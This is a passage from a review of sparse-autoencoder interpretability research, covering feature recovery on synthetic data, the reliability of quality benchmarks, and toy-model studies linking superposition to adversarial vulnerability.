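Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a commercial model, training autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on activations from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, and others responded to abstract subjects such as errors in code. On a typical token, fewer than 300 units were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations.

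Templeton and colleagues could not check their autoencoders' units against a list of known features, and they say they lack rigorous ways to tell whether the units capture what the model computes. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the units never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so the number of units can't be used as an estimate of the number of features.

### Checking the estimates against known features

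Invented features are now mainly used to test autoencoders. The experimenter mixes known features into artificial activations, trains an autoencoder on these, and compares its units with the known features.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, did this with 64 features and toy networks of 8, 16 and 32 neurons. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs. They gave each autoencoder 64 units, and for each feature they found the neuron and the autoencoder unit that correlated with it most strongly. At all three network sizes, the autoencoder units matched the features better on average than the neurons did.

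They also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Two networks could represent the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons, so comparing neurons would understate the networks' similarity. For example, if a neuron in one network carries a single feature and its closest counterpart mixes that feature equally with two others, the two neurons have a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58. Comparing autoencoder units instead of neurons made networks with 16 or 32 neurons look more similar, but networks with 8 neurons look less similar.

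Longon and colleagues also got mixed results on image networks. The autoencoders made two copies of one network look more alike at a late layer but less alike at an intermediate one. Without a list of these networks' features, the researchers can't tell whether an increase in similarity means that the autoencoders found the shared features or constructed something new.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got much worse results on a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 units, and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some unit's direction was above 0.8.

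| Feature frequencies | Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | BatchTopK | about 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| all equal | TopK | not comparable with the others | 99.9% |
| very unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |
| very unequal | TopK | about 71% | 43% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active units on each input, while the other three designs let that number vary. When all features were equally frequent, TopK found nearly every one, which shows that the other designs did not fail because the activations lacked information. When frequencies were unequal, all four designs mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

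A rough calculation helps explain how an autoencoder can account for two-thirds of the variance with almost none of the right directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and so explains about 12% of its squared length. Choosing 20 such directions one after another, each to fit what the earlier ones left over, would explain about 90%. An autoencoder does worse because it has to choose them in a single pass, but it can still reconstruct activations well with the wrong features.

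Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning and ran the usual quality tests. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well a written description predicts a unit's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting a concept from a unit, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing the model's answers.

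These scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's features. But the "random" autoencoders were still partly trained. In one version, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two unrelated directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Other versions were stricter and completely froze either the reading weights or the output directions, but the rest of the autoencoder could still learn.

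Other tests do detect a difference between trained autoencoders and ones with frozen random directions. Shi and colleagues point to an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025), in which an autoencoder had to reproduce a specific change in a model's behaviour by editing a few units. The trained autoencoders did markedly better. So the problem lies at least partly in the common quality scores, and the results don't show that training an autoencoder achieves nothing.

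Good recovery on synthetic data shows only that a method works under the conditions the experimenter built in. Every feature has one direction, and activations are sums of those directions. Longon and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues also gave their autoencoders exactly as many units as there were features, a number nobody knows for a language model. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't find features under such favourable conditions, anyone who expects it to do better in a real model needs to explain why. But failure isn't conclusive, since 3,200 unrelated directions in 100 dimensions may be harder to separate than the correlated features of text.

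### What an experimenter gains from a toy model

Toy models have the clearest advantage when researchers want to test a cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks easier to fool with small changes to the input. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how rare the features were. Because they knew the features, they could measure how many each network represented per dimension. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced superposition.

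Gorton and Lewis could not repeat their toy-model experiment in a real image network, because they could neither change the amount of superposition there nor measure it directly. They used the error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure instead. This error was lower for more robust networks, which they take to mean less superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a different indirect measure, used by Bereska and colleagues (2025), who found that robust training can increase the estimated number of features when the task is easy for the network. In a toy model, the features are known, so researchers could resolve the question by counting those the network represents.

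Known features can also reveal a flawed quality score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Shi et al.) tested one common score on a perfect set of answers, consisting of 4,096 true feature directions with their exact values. This set scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. A real language model could not have shown the error as plainly, because its true features are not known.

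The case against toy models is that experimenters choose the causes they test. In the compressed-computation networks, the experimenters' choice of loss and architecture largely decided what the neurons learned. An experimenter who builds a network with too few neurons, or adds a penalty that makes features collide, can show that the chosen cause is enough to produce polysemantic neurons, but not that the same cause is at work in a language model.

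Crowded features, rotated axes and a network's defences against noise could each make a language model's neurons polysemantic. Toy experiments make the first cause quite plausible, but Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Without that measurement, researchers can't say whether adding neurons to a language model would make its neurons much easier to label.
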